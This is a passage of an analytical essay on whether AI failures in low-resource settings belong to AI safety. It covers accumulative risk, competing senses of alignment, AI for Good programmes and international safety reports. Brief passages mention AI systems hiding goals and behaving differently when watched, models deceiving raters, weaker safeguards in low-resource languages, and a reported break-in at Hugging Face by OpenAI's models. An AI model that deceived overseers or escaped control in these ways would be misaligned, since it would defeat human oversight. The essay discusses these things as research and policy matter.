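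The everyday meaning of "existential" is legitimate, as when people call a lawsuit an existential threat to a company, but it matters whose existence is in question. At the Brookings event, Kereopa-Yorke used the word about Pacific nations that face rising seas and growing data centres. It is close to literally true for Tuvalu, which could lose its territory, although AI is only one of many sources of the emissions that are raising the seas.

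The ambiguity of "existential" does damage when someone uses it to claim money set aside for preventing human extinction, because a funder can agree that exclusion is existential for a trader without agreeing that it belongs in that budget. Orembo doesn't need the word, since her argument that a model can be safe in one country and unsafe in another applies equally to harms that nobody would call existential, such as a single wrong dose.

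## Whether local failures contribute to catastrophic risk

Someone who defines AI safety narrowly, as preventing catastrophe, can still argue that it covers some failures in clinics and welfare offices. Such failures might help cause a catastrophe. They might show early, and on a small scale, how dangerous systems behave. Or they might resemble catastrophic failures so closely that the same research would help with both.

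### Causing a catastrophe

Oladimeji thinks safety researchers overlook a path to catastrophe that doesn't require a superintelligence with the wrong goals: meaningful human oversight of AI can gradually erode where regulators are weak. He says authoritarian-leaning governments are already adopting AI surveillance, and that disinformation already exploits people who have had little help in judging what they read.

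Kasirzadeh (2024) offers a theoretical basis for this kind of argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The "decisive" hypothesis is that an abrupt event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as when a superintelligent system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

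In her illustration, set in 2040, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, states watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or each other riot, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation alone.

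Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how a loss of oversight could become permanent. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI produced most of a state's revenue and ran its police and bureaucracy, citizens might lose their influence even if they could still vote.

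That mechanism requires AI that can replace most human labour, which Telangana's name-matching software can't do. To connect the software to this kind of catastrophe, a researcher would have to show that officials who automate one decision become less able to reverse it, that the habit spreads to other departments, and that it lasts. Nobody has followed a welfare office long enough to know whether this happens.

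The damage would also have to spread beyond one country. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without destroying humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. Her reply applies less well to low-resource settings, many of which are poorly connected. A rural clinic with no internet access, for example, is unlikely to set off a financial crash. She also accepts, in a footnote, that not all social risks have existential implications.

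Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both papers model only the feedback that makes risks worse. People also resist, as journalists and an activist did in Telangana. A simple model shows why this matters:

damage next year = damage this year × (1 − share repaired) + new damage

Suppose AI failures damage a country's institutions every year, and the country can't survive a serious shock once the total damage passes 100 (an invented number).

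| New damage each year | Share repaired each year | Where the total settles | Passes 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50 | Never |
| 10 | 5% | 200 | In year 14 |
| 10 | 10% | 100 | Never quite |
| 5 | 5% | 100 | Never quite |

Failures that one country survives can ruin another, which supports Oladimeji's concern with weak institutions. Doubling the rate of repair does as much good in the long run as halving the rate of failure. But no one has measured either rate for a real country, and Kasirzadeh says researchers still lack ways to identify the thresholds and calculate how small risks combine.

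In *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety*, Usman describes a more direct causal link. He argues that the response to an AI-enabled biological attack in northern Nigeria would depend on networks of trust and communication built in Hausa. If a disease-surveillance tool missed reports in Hausa, health officials might learn of an outbreak late, and it could spread to other countries. They could test for this failure in a drill. This is better evidence for treating a language failure as an AI safety issue than a general claim that all failures weaken other systems.

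The general claim is also too broad. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to argue that lost prosperity and impaired learning could lead to catastrophe. Perhaps they could, but if "could add to fragility" is enough, almost any social harm qualifies and the narrow definition no longer differs from the broad one. Some researchers already use the term "accumulative" without implying catastrophe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to risks that build up through repeated everyday use of AI, and treats them as a separate category from existential risks.

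Oladimeji also makes an argument that doesn't depend on local failures. He says the norms that governments are negotiating at the ITU and elsewhere in the UN will shape AI governance for decades, and that African countries take part with little technical capacity. Rules written without them may fail in Africa without the negotiators noticing. Like Abungu's work, this argument fits the narrow definition fairly easily because it concerns advanced AI. It is a good reason to train African negotiators, but it doesn't show that a garbled dose should count as a catastrophic risk.

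### Revealing how dangerous systems behave

AI systems in low-resource settings often face inputs that differ from their training data, and few people check their work. Very advanced AI may also face situations its training did not cover, under supervisors who can't follow what it is doing. Failures at a clinic in Kisumu might therefore give early warning of similar failures in more advanced systems.

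Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, defends this kind of reasoning from present systems to future ones. He argues that machine learning produces misaligned systems by default, and that more capable systems will be both harder to align and more harmful when misaligned. Bengio and colleagues, however, consider it unclear whether present cases foreshadow a loss of control.

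Even if Dung is right, the kind of failure the clinic observes matters. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. A misread scan is incompetence, and even a thousand misread scans would provide very little evidence about whether a highly skilled system might pursue a goal its developers never intended. Useful evidence would show a capable system doing the wrong thing skilfully, and preferably behaving differently when people were watching.

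Such a record is unlikely where supervision is thin. Researchers learned a great deal from Penda's clinics, but a clinic without Penda's records and audits might have had worse failures without anyone learning from them. The warnings may not come early either, since Bengio and colleagues put AI use in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America at probably below 10% of the population in February 2026. Researchers can also simulate unfamiliar data and absent supervisors in a laboratory without putting patients at risk.

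Real deployments are more informative about the people supervising AI. Clinicians in Nairobi often adopted potentially harmful advice, and officials in Hyderabad believed the software over Bismillah Bee. Keeping advanced AI under human control will also depend on busy people noticing errors and acting on them. These results may understate how hard that will be, because neither system was trying to deceive anyone.

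*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards built and tested mainly in English can work less reliably in other languages. This matters to developers regardless of which harms they most want to prevent.

### Two senses of "alignment"

Oladimeji's claim about resemblance comes from his work on language tools. Developers commonly train models by having people rate the models' answers, and he says most of those raters, like most of the training text, are Western. The models therefore often learn ideas about distress, proper conduct and social norms that are wrong for West Africa. He calls this a problem of alignment as well as accuracy because it determines whose values a system encodes.

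The claim about distress has some support. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) says general-purpose models often misread the idioms and proverbs Nigerians use for emotional pain, though it gives this as a reason for building a new tool, not as a result. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025) cites a study in which Nepali ways of describing distress in the "heart-mind" matched Western ideas of depression poorly. According to *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), African psychologies also differ from Western ones, tying a person's mental health to that of the community instead of focusing on the individual.

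A chatbot can misunderstand what a user says, or it can understand her and give advice that conflicts with her values. Suppose a Yoruba speaker tells a chatbot that a quarrel with her brothers keeps her awake. If the model misreads a proverb and treats her as an ordinary insomniac, that is an error of accuracy, which better Yoruba would fix. But it might understand every word and advise her to put herself first and avoid her family, when she believes she can't be well until the family is reconciled. Training on more Yoruba text might not fix this, because the disagreement is about values.

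Many Yoruba speakers would welcome the advice, especially if the brothers were violent, so replacing one set of norms with another doesn't solve the problem. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair ways of deciding which values to encode, rather than to identify the true moral theory.

Whether this is "alignment" in the sense that worries people about catastrophe is another question. Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts:

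| Concept | What people want to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's measurable behaviour | Its developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | A system in its real setting | An outside moral standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very advanced AI | Goals that do not lead to a takeover |

Oladimeji's complaint is mainly about social judiciousness, while the narrow definition of AI safety is mainly about takeover avoidance. A system can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a chatbot that gives a Nigerian patient advice suited to California may be doing exactly what its developer wanted, and a system with a hidden goal could follow Yoruba norms faultlessly for as long as it needed people's approval.

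Oladimeji isn't misusing the word "alignment", however. Kulveit and colleagues, who write about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, use it for how far any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also offers a common structure, in which misalignment arises when people give a system the wrong objective or when people and the system have different information. Jordan's cash-aid formula, which treats a high electricity bill as a sign of wealth, has the wrong objective in this sense, and so might a system that seeks power. But failures that share this structure may still need different remedies.

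A bad result alone also doesn't make the Yoruba case misalignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that researchers should specify what a system is meant to do beforehand, because people can easily reconstruct an intention to fit whatever happened. For a mental health tool, patients and clinicians could write down what they consider a good answer before anyone tests the model.

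### Whether a fix for one helps with the other

The best candidate for a shared mechanism is training on people's ratings, which teaches a model to produce what its raters approve of. The model learns Western norms if the raters are Western, and it can also learn to give persuasive false answers if the raters can't spot them. Hiring Yoruba-speaking raters would help with the norms but not with the false answers, since a confident falsehood can fool a rater in Ibadan as easily as one in Boston. A method that helped raters catch falsehoods would not change the Western norms.

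Some fixes for one risk may worsen another. Jha and colleagues give the example of stopping models from making things up. Someone concerned about misinformation will want this, while someone concerned about takeover may object that it makes a scheming system more capable unless other precautions come with it. Cultural knowledge can also both help and harm, because a model that understands how people in Kano express fear is better able to comfort them and to manipulate them.

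The four cases do poorly on these tests.

| Case | Could it help cause a catastrophe? | Could it reveal or resemble one? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated prescription | Not by itself, though similar errors could delay the response to an epidemic | Little, because the tool lacks skill |
| Screening tool | No | It could show how well staff catch a machine's mistakes |
| Benefits algorithm | Possibly, if officials permanently lost the ability to overrule it | It shows officials deferring to software, but the software is old |
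| Missing tool | No | No, because there is no system to observe |

Most clinical errors therefore fall outside AI safety if the field is limited to catastrophic risk, and so does the lack of a tool. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many catastrophes would be larger versions of familiar social harms, but that doesn't put either problem within the field, because an AI takeover would not be a larger version of a wrong dose.

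It is also uncomfortable to value local failures only as evidence about catastrophic risk. A researcher who sees a failure in northern Ethiopia this way has no reason to go back once it is on record, and might even prefer that nobody fix it until the study is over. The patient would have the same claim to a correct translation even if her case taught researchers nothing. Usman deliberately argues from the value of these failures as evidence, saying that she isn't asking for inclusion as a courtesy and that the field should care about the consequences on its own terms. This may be the argument most likely to persuade a funder who cares only about catastrophe, but it offers patients no protection if researchers find a cheaper source of evidence.

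A defender can answer that people whose aims only partly overlap can still share work. Suppose a set of safety tests in Hausa costs $100,000, and is worth $60,000 to a foundation worried about catastrophe and $70,000 to a health ministry worried about patients. Neither would pay for it alone, but both gain if they split the bill.

Vij and colleagues give an example of such work. Government bodies from nine jurisdictions, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, translated more than 6,000 test prompts and had people check the answers in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The two models they tested are now old, and the prompts covered topics such as privacy and crime rather than AI takeover. But they found that literal translations make poor tests and that an AI judge still needs human checks. Both findings would be useful to someone testing for local or catastrophic harm.

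Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as outside evaluations and filtering training data, serve several ideals of alignment. But they deny that the ideals are broadly complementary, and say they have found no published argument for that view. That seems right, and it means that partners have to show the overlap project by project. The foundation would have a reason to help pay for the Hausa tests, but almost none to pay for a glossary of Tigrinya medical terms, even though the glossary might save more patients.

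## What "AI for Good" covers, and what it does with harms

A glossary of Tigrinya medical terms is hard to fund as protection against catastrophe, but it would fit easily into AI for Good, where a project needs only a social purpose. Penda's assistant and Thailand's eye screening would fit too. It is less clear that AI for Good is suited to handling the failures of such tools, because a programme set up to help people may have no settled way of responding when it harms someone.

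### A summit, a research topic and a label

The first AI for Good Global Summit took place in Geneva in June 2017. ITU (2017) organised it with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions, and twenty UN agencies. In its announcement, *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes "new frontier" for sustainable development* (2017), ITU promised talks on using AI against poverty, hunger and disease, and "in parallel" on developing it safely and guarding against unintended consequences. By the 2018 summit, which ITU described as "action-oriented", the emphasis had moved to finding practical applications.

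By July 2026 the summit shared a week with a UN forum on digital development, and together they drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports the addition of a group that will work on keeping AI agents trustworthy and accountable, and of a commission chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. In her keynote, *Together for AI for Good* (2026), ITU's head, Bogdan-Martin, mentioned the warning that the next AI system might be the last that people can control. The summit therefore discusses subjects that count as AI safety under the narrow definition.

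Researchers took up the idea as "AI for social good". *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) defines it as designing, developing and deploying AI in ways that prevent, reduce or solve problems for human life or the natural world, or that bring about socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments. The paper draws on 27 projects, some successful and some not, to derive seven factors that designers should consider.

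| Factor | What it asks of designers |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and test them in small steps |
| Safeguards against manipulation | Stop people gaming the inputs, and avoid mistaking a symptom for a cause |
| Suitable intervention | Consult users, and let them ignore or change the advice |
| Suitable explanation | Explain results in terms the recipient understands, and disclose the system's purpose |
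| Privacy and consent | Keep to what people agreed to when they gave their data |
| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant data that would build in bias |
| Human-friendly meaning | Leave people free to decide what things mean to them |

The first factor amounts to a safety procedure. Designers test the system in a protected setting, expand its use only if it passes, and stay ready to halt it as soon as a hazard appears. Floridi and colleagues treat safety as an obvious requirement and note that tests can show a system is unsafe but can never show it is safe everywhere. They also say that doing good isn't enough, because other harms may offset the benefit. One of their examples is IBM's cancer software, which relied on American medical protocols and artificial patient data and gave doctors wrong treatment suggestions.

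So the academic version of AI for Good already includes much of what a safety engineer would want. But these are recommendations to designers, and the paper leaves the question of who should check compliance for later work.

### How programmes choose and judge projects

ITU publishes collections of projects. *AI for Good-Innovate for Impact* (2024) lists clarity, fit with the UN's development goals, and the potential to grow among its criteria. ITU accepted 160 of 234 submissions for the next edition, *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* (2025).

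Projects presented as "AI for Good" vary widely. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists speech technology for Tanzanian languages and an ultrasound tool for detecting tuberculosis, but also software that helps companies manage bids for contracts and a fleet of 100 driverless electric vehicles for open-pit coal mining. VentureBeat's *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) complained that companies such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft never justified calling their projects good, and implied that working on health or energy was enough. The coal-mining project suggests that this complaint still has some force.

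ITU also gives prizes, and its *AI for Good Impact Awards* page lists five criteria: innovation, impact, contribution to global challenges, sustainability and ethics. Impact means measurable benefits, and ethics includes privacy and accountability, but none of the criteria covers how many people a project has harmed or what happened to them afterwards. Past judges include employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Lenovo. One of the 2025 winners was Digital Green, a non-profit whose FarmerChat gives farming advice by voice, text and photo. Randomised trials of FarmerChat were still under way in 2026, so the judges can't have known whether it made farmers better off.

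Other programmes examine their results more closely. In January 2025 the Agency Fund, which supports non-profit organisations, started a year-long scheme with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They chose eight organisations in health, farming and education, and lent them engineers. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator* reports failures as well as successes. In Kenya, Jacaranda Health cut the share of Swahili words its software misheard from 89% to 15%. In South Africa, fewer mothers answered a charity's survey when AI personalised the questions than when the questionnaire was fixed.

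### The case for handling harms there

The people who run such programmes have some clear advantages over AI safety researchers. They usually begin with a local problem, such as a call centre with more questions from pregnant women than its nurses can answer. They have run trials in villages and clinics for decades. The outcome they care about is whether people end up healthier or richer, which testing a model alone cannot show.

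The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) divides AI evaluation into four levels. The centre's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive helped to write, applies these levels to FarmerChat.

1. **The model.** The team decides what a good answer looks like, collects realistic questions with ideal answers, and scores the system against them. At a minimum it needs 30 to 50 questions, a measure of safety and a pass mark set before release. On one test of crop advice, extra training raised the share of correct advice that FarmerChat's model produced from 26% to more than half.
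2. **The product.** The team tracks who uses the tool and where they give up, then compares different versions. Dropping a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%.
3. **The user.** The team finds out whether people think or act differently, and watches for at least one early sign of harm. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice.
4. **The outcome.** A trial compares people who have the tool with people who don't. The team must choose the comparison carefully, since the alternative may be a human adviser and not nothing. It must also keep track of versions, because the tool may change during the trial.

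The method's weak point is its minimum safety check. If 2% of a tool's answers were dangerous, a test of 50 random questions would turn up none of them more than a third of the time. FarmerChat has handled about 16 million interactions, and 2% of those would be 320,000. The playbook recommends red-teaming but doesn't include it in the minimum check.

Evaluators also disagree about when to run an outcome trial. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, from a research network known for randomised trials, advises funders not to demand one too early. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* would run one as soon as the model and product work, then repeat it when enough has changed. An early trial may waste money on a version that nobody will use a year later. But FarmerChat reached some 1.6 million farmers before its trials had reported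 results. Reaching that many people without results may be tolerable for planting advice, but much less so for advice on a child's fever. IDinsight's earlier trial seems better for tools that can injure people.

### Disappointments and wrongs

The main objection to leaving harms with AI for Good is that its programmes treat a failure as a disappointment. In her keynote, for example, Bogdan-Martin imagined a pregnant woman asking a popular language model about swollen legs. In English, the woman would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, which kills more than 70,000 mothers a year, but in Kiswahili she might be told there was nothing to worry about. Bogdan-Martin then praised Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos who had built a speech recognition system for Kiswahili, but asked nothing of the company whose model gave the false reassurance in her example.

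The speech was meant to encourage young engineers, not to set policy, and Adegoke's work may well help. But a safety investigator would have started with the company, asking whether it knew about the problem and why it still offered the service in Kiswahili.

Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, in *'AI for Social Good,' is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, trace this attitude to people describing such projects as voluntary and purely altruistic. The beneficiaries usually don't pay, so they can't take their money elsewhere. Governments also present services that were never gifts, such as automated welfare, as a social good. A family that has lost its benefits then seems to be asking for a favour when it is asking for something it is owed.

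The playbook's policy brief partly shares this gap. It explains how to reduce risks at every level, but has no step for telling a user that the advice was wrong or for compensating her. Development funders can offer recourse, as the World Bank has done since 1993 through its Inspection Panel, which takes complaints from people who believe a Bank-financed project has harmed them. A funder of AI projects could set up something similar.

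The summit's independence is another difficulty. Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, was due to give a keynote there in July 2025. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that the organisers asked her hours beforehand to remove references to Palestine and Israel, a slide accusing Meta of downloading data illegally, and the logos of companies she linked to war crimes. She made most of the cuts but kept the logos. In a note to Birhane's account on the news site Coda, ITU said that speakers were welcome to share their views, but it did not deny demanding the changes. Birhane also objects that the summit measures itself by attendance, sponsorship and the number of apps rather than by whether lives improve. A forum that depends on companies for sponsorship and speakers is a poor place to report harms caused by their products, though one dispute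 doesn't show that the summit suppresses every criticism.

### Whether the framing hides causes

Critics also say that AI for Good directs attention to the wrong problem. *The 'AI for Good' Agenda* (Hernández Jurado and Maitra, 2025) describes a system that officials in Argentina developed with Microsoft to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Its backers claimed 86% accuracy. Hernández Jurado and Maitra argue that the system treated pregnancy as a fact about individual girls and drew attention away from poverty, schooling, contraception and sex education. It also put more of the girls' lives under surveillance. They make a similar argument about Colombia's system for ranking welfare claimants, where the pursuit of efficiency and fraud detection made it harder for people to contest their exclusion.

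The accuracy figure would be little evidence of benefit even if it were right, because a girl gains from a correct prediction only if someone then offers her help that she wants. Still, Hernández Jurado and Maitra don't show that Argentina would have spent more on sex education without the software. They chose cases that journalists and academics had already criticised, and they accept that AI can benefit most of the world. Even so, they sensibly recommend defining the problem with the people affected and considering low-tech solutions before deciding on AI.

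Ben Green makes the argument in general terms in *"Good" isn't good enough*, comparing the field to a "greedy algorithm", a procedure that always takes the next step that looks best. It can stop at the top of a small hill, even with a mountain nearby, because every step from there leads down. Similarly, small improvements to Telangana's matching software could make it harder to replace with a better system.

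Green is right that people running a project should be able to explain what they mean by "good". His *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) found no working definition in the field. But that isn't a reason for reformers to refuse small steps. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that social change depends on many people's work, and that some computing research can support broader reform. A patient who needs her prescription translated this afternoon can't wait for a better health system, and translating it correctly doesn't obviously delay reform.

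### A duty not to injure and a duty to help

These complaints rest on an old distinction in ethics between the duty not to injure people and the duty to help them. The duty not to injure is owed to everyone, and whoever breaks it wrongs a particular person, who can demand that the injury stop and often that someone make up for it. The duty to help is usually looser. A doctor may have to do something for the sick of the world, but she can choose whom to help, when and how much, and no single patient in another country can claim her time. John Stuart Mill used this difference to separate justice, which concerns what someone can claim as a right, from charity, which nobody can claim as a right.

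In their principles for AI, Floridi and colleagues call the duty to avoid harm "nonmaleficence" and the duty to do good "beneficence". They say that AI for social good must satisfy beneficence in particular. But a person who has chosen to help must still avoid causing injury, just as a surgeon who operates for free must still wash her hands.

Gains and losses also count differently under the two duties. In the imaginary clinic described earlier, 410 patients gained correct treatment from a tool and 60 lost it. A programme concerned only with helping could report a large success. But if the clinic had used the tool carelessly, the 60 would still have a complaint that the other patients' gains would not remove.

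The nurse's mistranslated prescription mainly involves the duty not to injure. If the developer knew that its tool often garbled doses in that language, it should have warned users, and the hospital should tell the patient what happened and treat the effects. Paying for a better translation system would be welcome, but it would not settle what the developer and the hospital owe the patient. Whoever introduced the screening tool without testing it locally should stop relying on it and call back the patients it may have wrongly cleared. Extending screening to more villages is a form of help, and a health ministry has some freedom to decide where to begin.

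The benefits algorithm is the clearest case of injustice, because it mistakenly takes away food aid that the law entitles a family to. That aid belongs to the family, even if it looks like charity from the state. The state should restore the family's card and make up the missed rations, and the software's help to other families doesn't offset what the state owes this one.

Nobody has injured the patients who lack a diagnostic tool, so the duty is normally one of help, and no particular company has it. A possible exception comes from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who argues that rich countries harm the global poor by imposing unfair economic rules, which would make much of their aid closer to compensation. Hernández Jurado and Maitra note that Africa supplies minerals and cheap labour for AI. If a company had underpaid Kenyan workers to train its models, it would owe them wages as a matter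 of justice, but this would give patients with a neglected disease no special claim to a diagnostic tool.

A duty to help can still be urgent, and a government may be legally required to provide care when a foreign company is not. People working in AI for Good should not treat everything in the field as optional just because much of it is.

### Whether safety delays useful tools

If programmes took on stricter duties, some useful tools would arrive later, and that delay would also harm people, although they usually can't be identified. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes a common fear that putting safety first will slow the adoption of AI and deprive poorer countries of its benefits.

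In a companion paper, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, call the choice between safety and development a "false dichotomy", because many safety measures are conditions for lasting benefits. People won't use a tool they distrust, and investors avoid countries whose rules they can't predict. The evidence comes mostly from other technologies:

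- The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never operated, which Wiaterek and colleagues blame on neglect of local risks.
- M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, spread because its security and institutional backing reassured users.
- A cyberattack on Costa Rica's government in 2022 cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP.

These examples support the argument less firmly than they seem to. Bataan shows that it is cheaper to examine hazards before building, but someone who thinks the plant should have opened would blame the loss on caution. Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, before the country had a law on mobile payments, so it is also an example of a regulator not delaying a useful service. Wiaterek and colleagues also repeat an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. The two figures can't both be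 right, since Africa's combined GDP was well over $2 trillion.

The trade-off is sometimes real. Suppose the imaginary clinic sees 1,000 patients a month. The untested tool would lead to 350 more correct treatments a month than no tool, and the locally tested version to 500 more, but testing takes three months. If the clinic must choose one version and keep it, waiting produces fewer correct treatments in total for the first ten months and more after that. The clinic could instead use the untested tool at once and replace it with the tested version after three months. That would produce 1,050 more correct treatments than waiting, but about 180 patients who would have been treated correctly without the tool would not be.

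Nobody would know these numbers in advance, and an untested tool could be worse than none. That is a good reason to take the small steps that Floridi and colleagues recommend. The clinic could start with a few clinicians who check every answer, and expand only when the results justify it. Some patients would benefit early, and fewer would bear the risk than in a full rollout.

National rules are harder to apply in small steps. In *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit*, Chetty, who directs Research ICT Africa, calls voluntary company pledges a "precarious foundation" and suggests that countries could require generative AI models to pass rigorous safety tests before the public can use them. This might delay new models by only a few weeks in a country with capable testers, but a country without them would have to block every new model or approve models it had not properly examined,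 unless it could rely on a neighbour's results.

### Sending the results back

*'AI for Good' Partnerships Can Make AI Better* (Joshi, 2024) proposes a way for one project to serve both purposes. In most partnerships, a developer gives a charity free or cheap access to its model and the exchange ends there. Joshi wants charities to keep testing the model, try to make it fail, and report what they find so that the developer can correct it. In return, the developer would help them assess risks and agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone uses the tool.

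Her example is a system that estimates cattle weight. Its developers trained it on large Western breeds, and it classified lean Kenyan cows as undernourished. Local herders lost trust in AI tools. Under her proposal, the herders' complaint would reach the developers, who could correct the model for everyone with lean cattle. Building the tool would be AI for Good, and finding and reporting the failure would be safety work, at least on the broad definition.

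The charities in the Agency Fund's scheme already produce the necessary material when they collect questions and expert answers. But the fund reports that tests in languages such as Swahili and Hausa often rely on small samples, that data is expensive to gather, and that organisations have little incentive to share it. Developers would probably have to pay for the work. They may have some reason to, because the lessons could improve products they sell elsewhere, as Joshi expects.

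That commercial benefit is also a danger. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet discuss "ethics dumping", in which organisations use practices in countries with weaker rules that would be unacceptable at home. They cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections before using them in Britain and the United States. A company that learned about its model's mistakes from poor patients, then sold the improved version to rich hospitals, would be doing something similar. Charities can avoid much of this by testing on invented cases before any patient depends on the answers. A grant agreement could also require the developer to respond to a report of dangerous advice within a fixed time, and let the charity switch the tool off until the developer responds.

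## How international bodies and safety institutes have drawn the line

Writing an official report or a public institute's testing plan requires deciding which AI harms count as safety issues. The clearest recorded decision came in February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope.

### A report that narrowed its scope

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The first edition, published in January 2025, sorted the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bias had its own heading under malfunctions, alongside reliability and loss of control. The systemic risks included environmental damage, risks to privacy and copyright, and a "global AI R&D divide", in which a few countries do most of the research and poorer ones come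 to depend on them. The 2025 edition therefore treated the divide as a risk from AI, but that category covered who builds the systems rather than what happens to patients who use them.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the three groups but dropped the headings for bias, the divide, the environment, privacy and copyright. They limited the report to "emerging risks", defined as risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. They chose this scope because careful analysis is valuable where so much is uncertain, and because they wanted to complement broader assessments such as the UN scientific panel's. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments singled out the frontier as a source of particular safety risks while recognising wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

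The new scope is somewhat broader than the narrow definition of AI safety. The 2026 edition still covers scams, fake intimate images, job losses and threats to people's autonomy, few of which would be catastrophes. Its scope depends on how capable the systems are, regardless of the size of the harm. It also keeps a chapter on reliability, which covers invented information, faulty code and misleading advice, and a chatbot that misstates a dose could fit there. But the report no longer has a heading for failures that mostly affect particular groups.

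The narrowing did not affect two of the four cases, the benefits algorithm and the screening tool. Both editions of the report cover only general-purpose AI, and each of these systems does a single task, either matching welfare records or reading scans.

Leaving the wider subjects to the UN panel was also somewhat risky, because the panel had published nothing when Bengio and colleagues pointed readers to it. The UN General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, according to South Centre (2026), a research body of developing countries.

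### The UN panel's wider mandate

The General Assembly asked the panel to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI together, and to help improve countries' capacity to use it. The mandate excludes military uses, so the armed drones on Segun and colleagues' list of African risks fall outside it. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. He also led the report that narrowed its scope, and the panel is meant to cover the rest, so the split looks more like a division of labour than a disagreement about what matters.

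The July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers most of the topics that the other report had dropped. It discusses bias, privacy and the environment at some length but mentions copyright only in passing. The UN (2026) lists seven domains of findings, and the only one with "safety" in its name is the one that includes child safety. The UN expects a comprehensive report in 2027.

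Uneven performance turns up all over the preliminary report:

| Part of the report | What the panel puts there |
|---|---|
| Unequal inputs and outcomes | Most of the world's 7,000 languages are underserved, and badly tested systems can discriminate |
| The AI divide | Models give unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages |
| Security | Bias is an alignment risk, along with deception, flattery of users and loss of control |
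| Culture and flourishing | Translation software confuses Tigrinya medical terms |
| Governance and reliability | Evaluators should test the deployed system, including its users, and not the model alone |

Some of these placements are odd. The panel calls the Tigrinya mistranslations potentially life-threatening, yet it puts them under culture. A health official who read only the health findings would learn that validated tools can fail where local conditions differ, but wouldn't learn about the insecticides. The security entry is bolder, because it puts bias in the same category as loss of control. It uses "alignment" to cover any gap between a system's behaviour and human goals and values, a definition broad enough to include Oladimeji's complaint about chatbots and West African norms.

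The panel has since published two short briefs, which treat separately the subjects its mandate combined. The first, in September 2026, covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. The second, in November, covered capacity-building. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, lists among its findings that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages. Because this is a weakness in a model's safeguards, it could just as well have appeared in a brief on safety.

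One conclusion of the second brief is too optimistic. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that countries can avoid many AI risks by building narrower systems or adapting open models. This would avoid some of the risks of frontier models, but Thailand's eye-screening software and Telangana's record-matching were both narrow systems, and the panel's July report warns that adapting an open model can weaken its safeguards.

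### Where a catalogue of risks files the same failure

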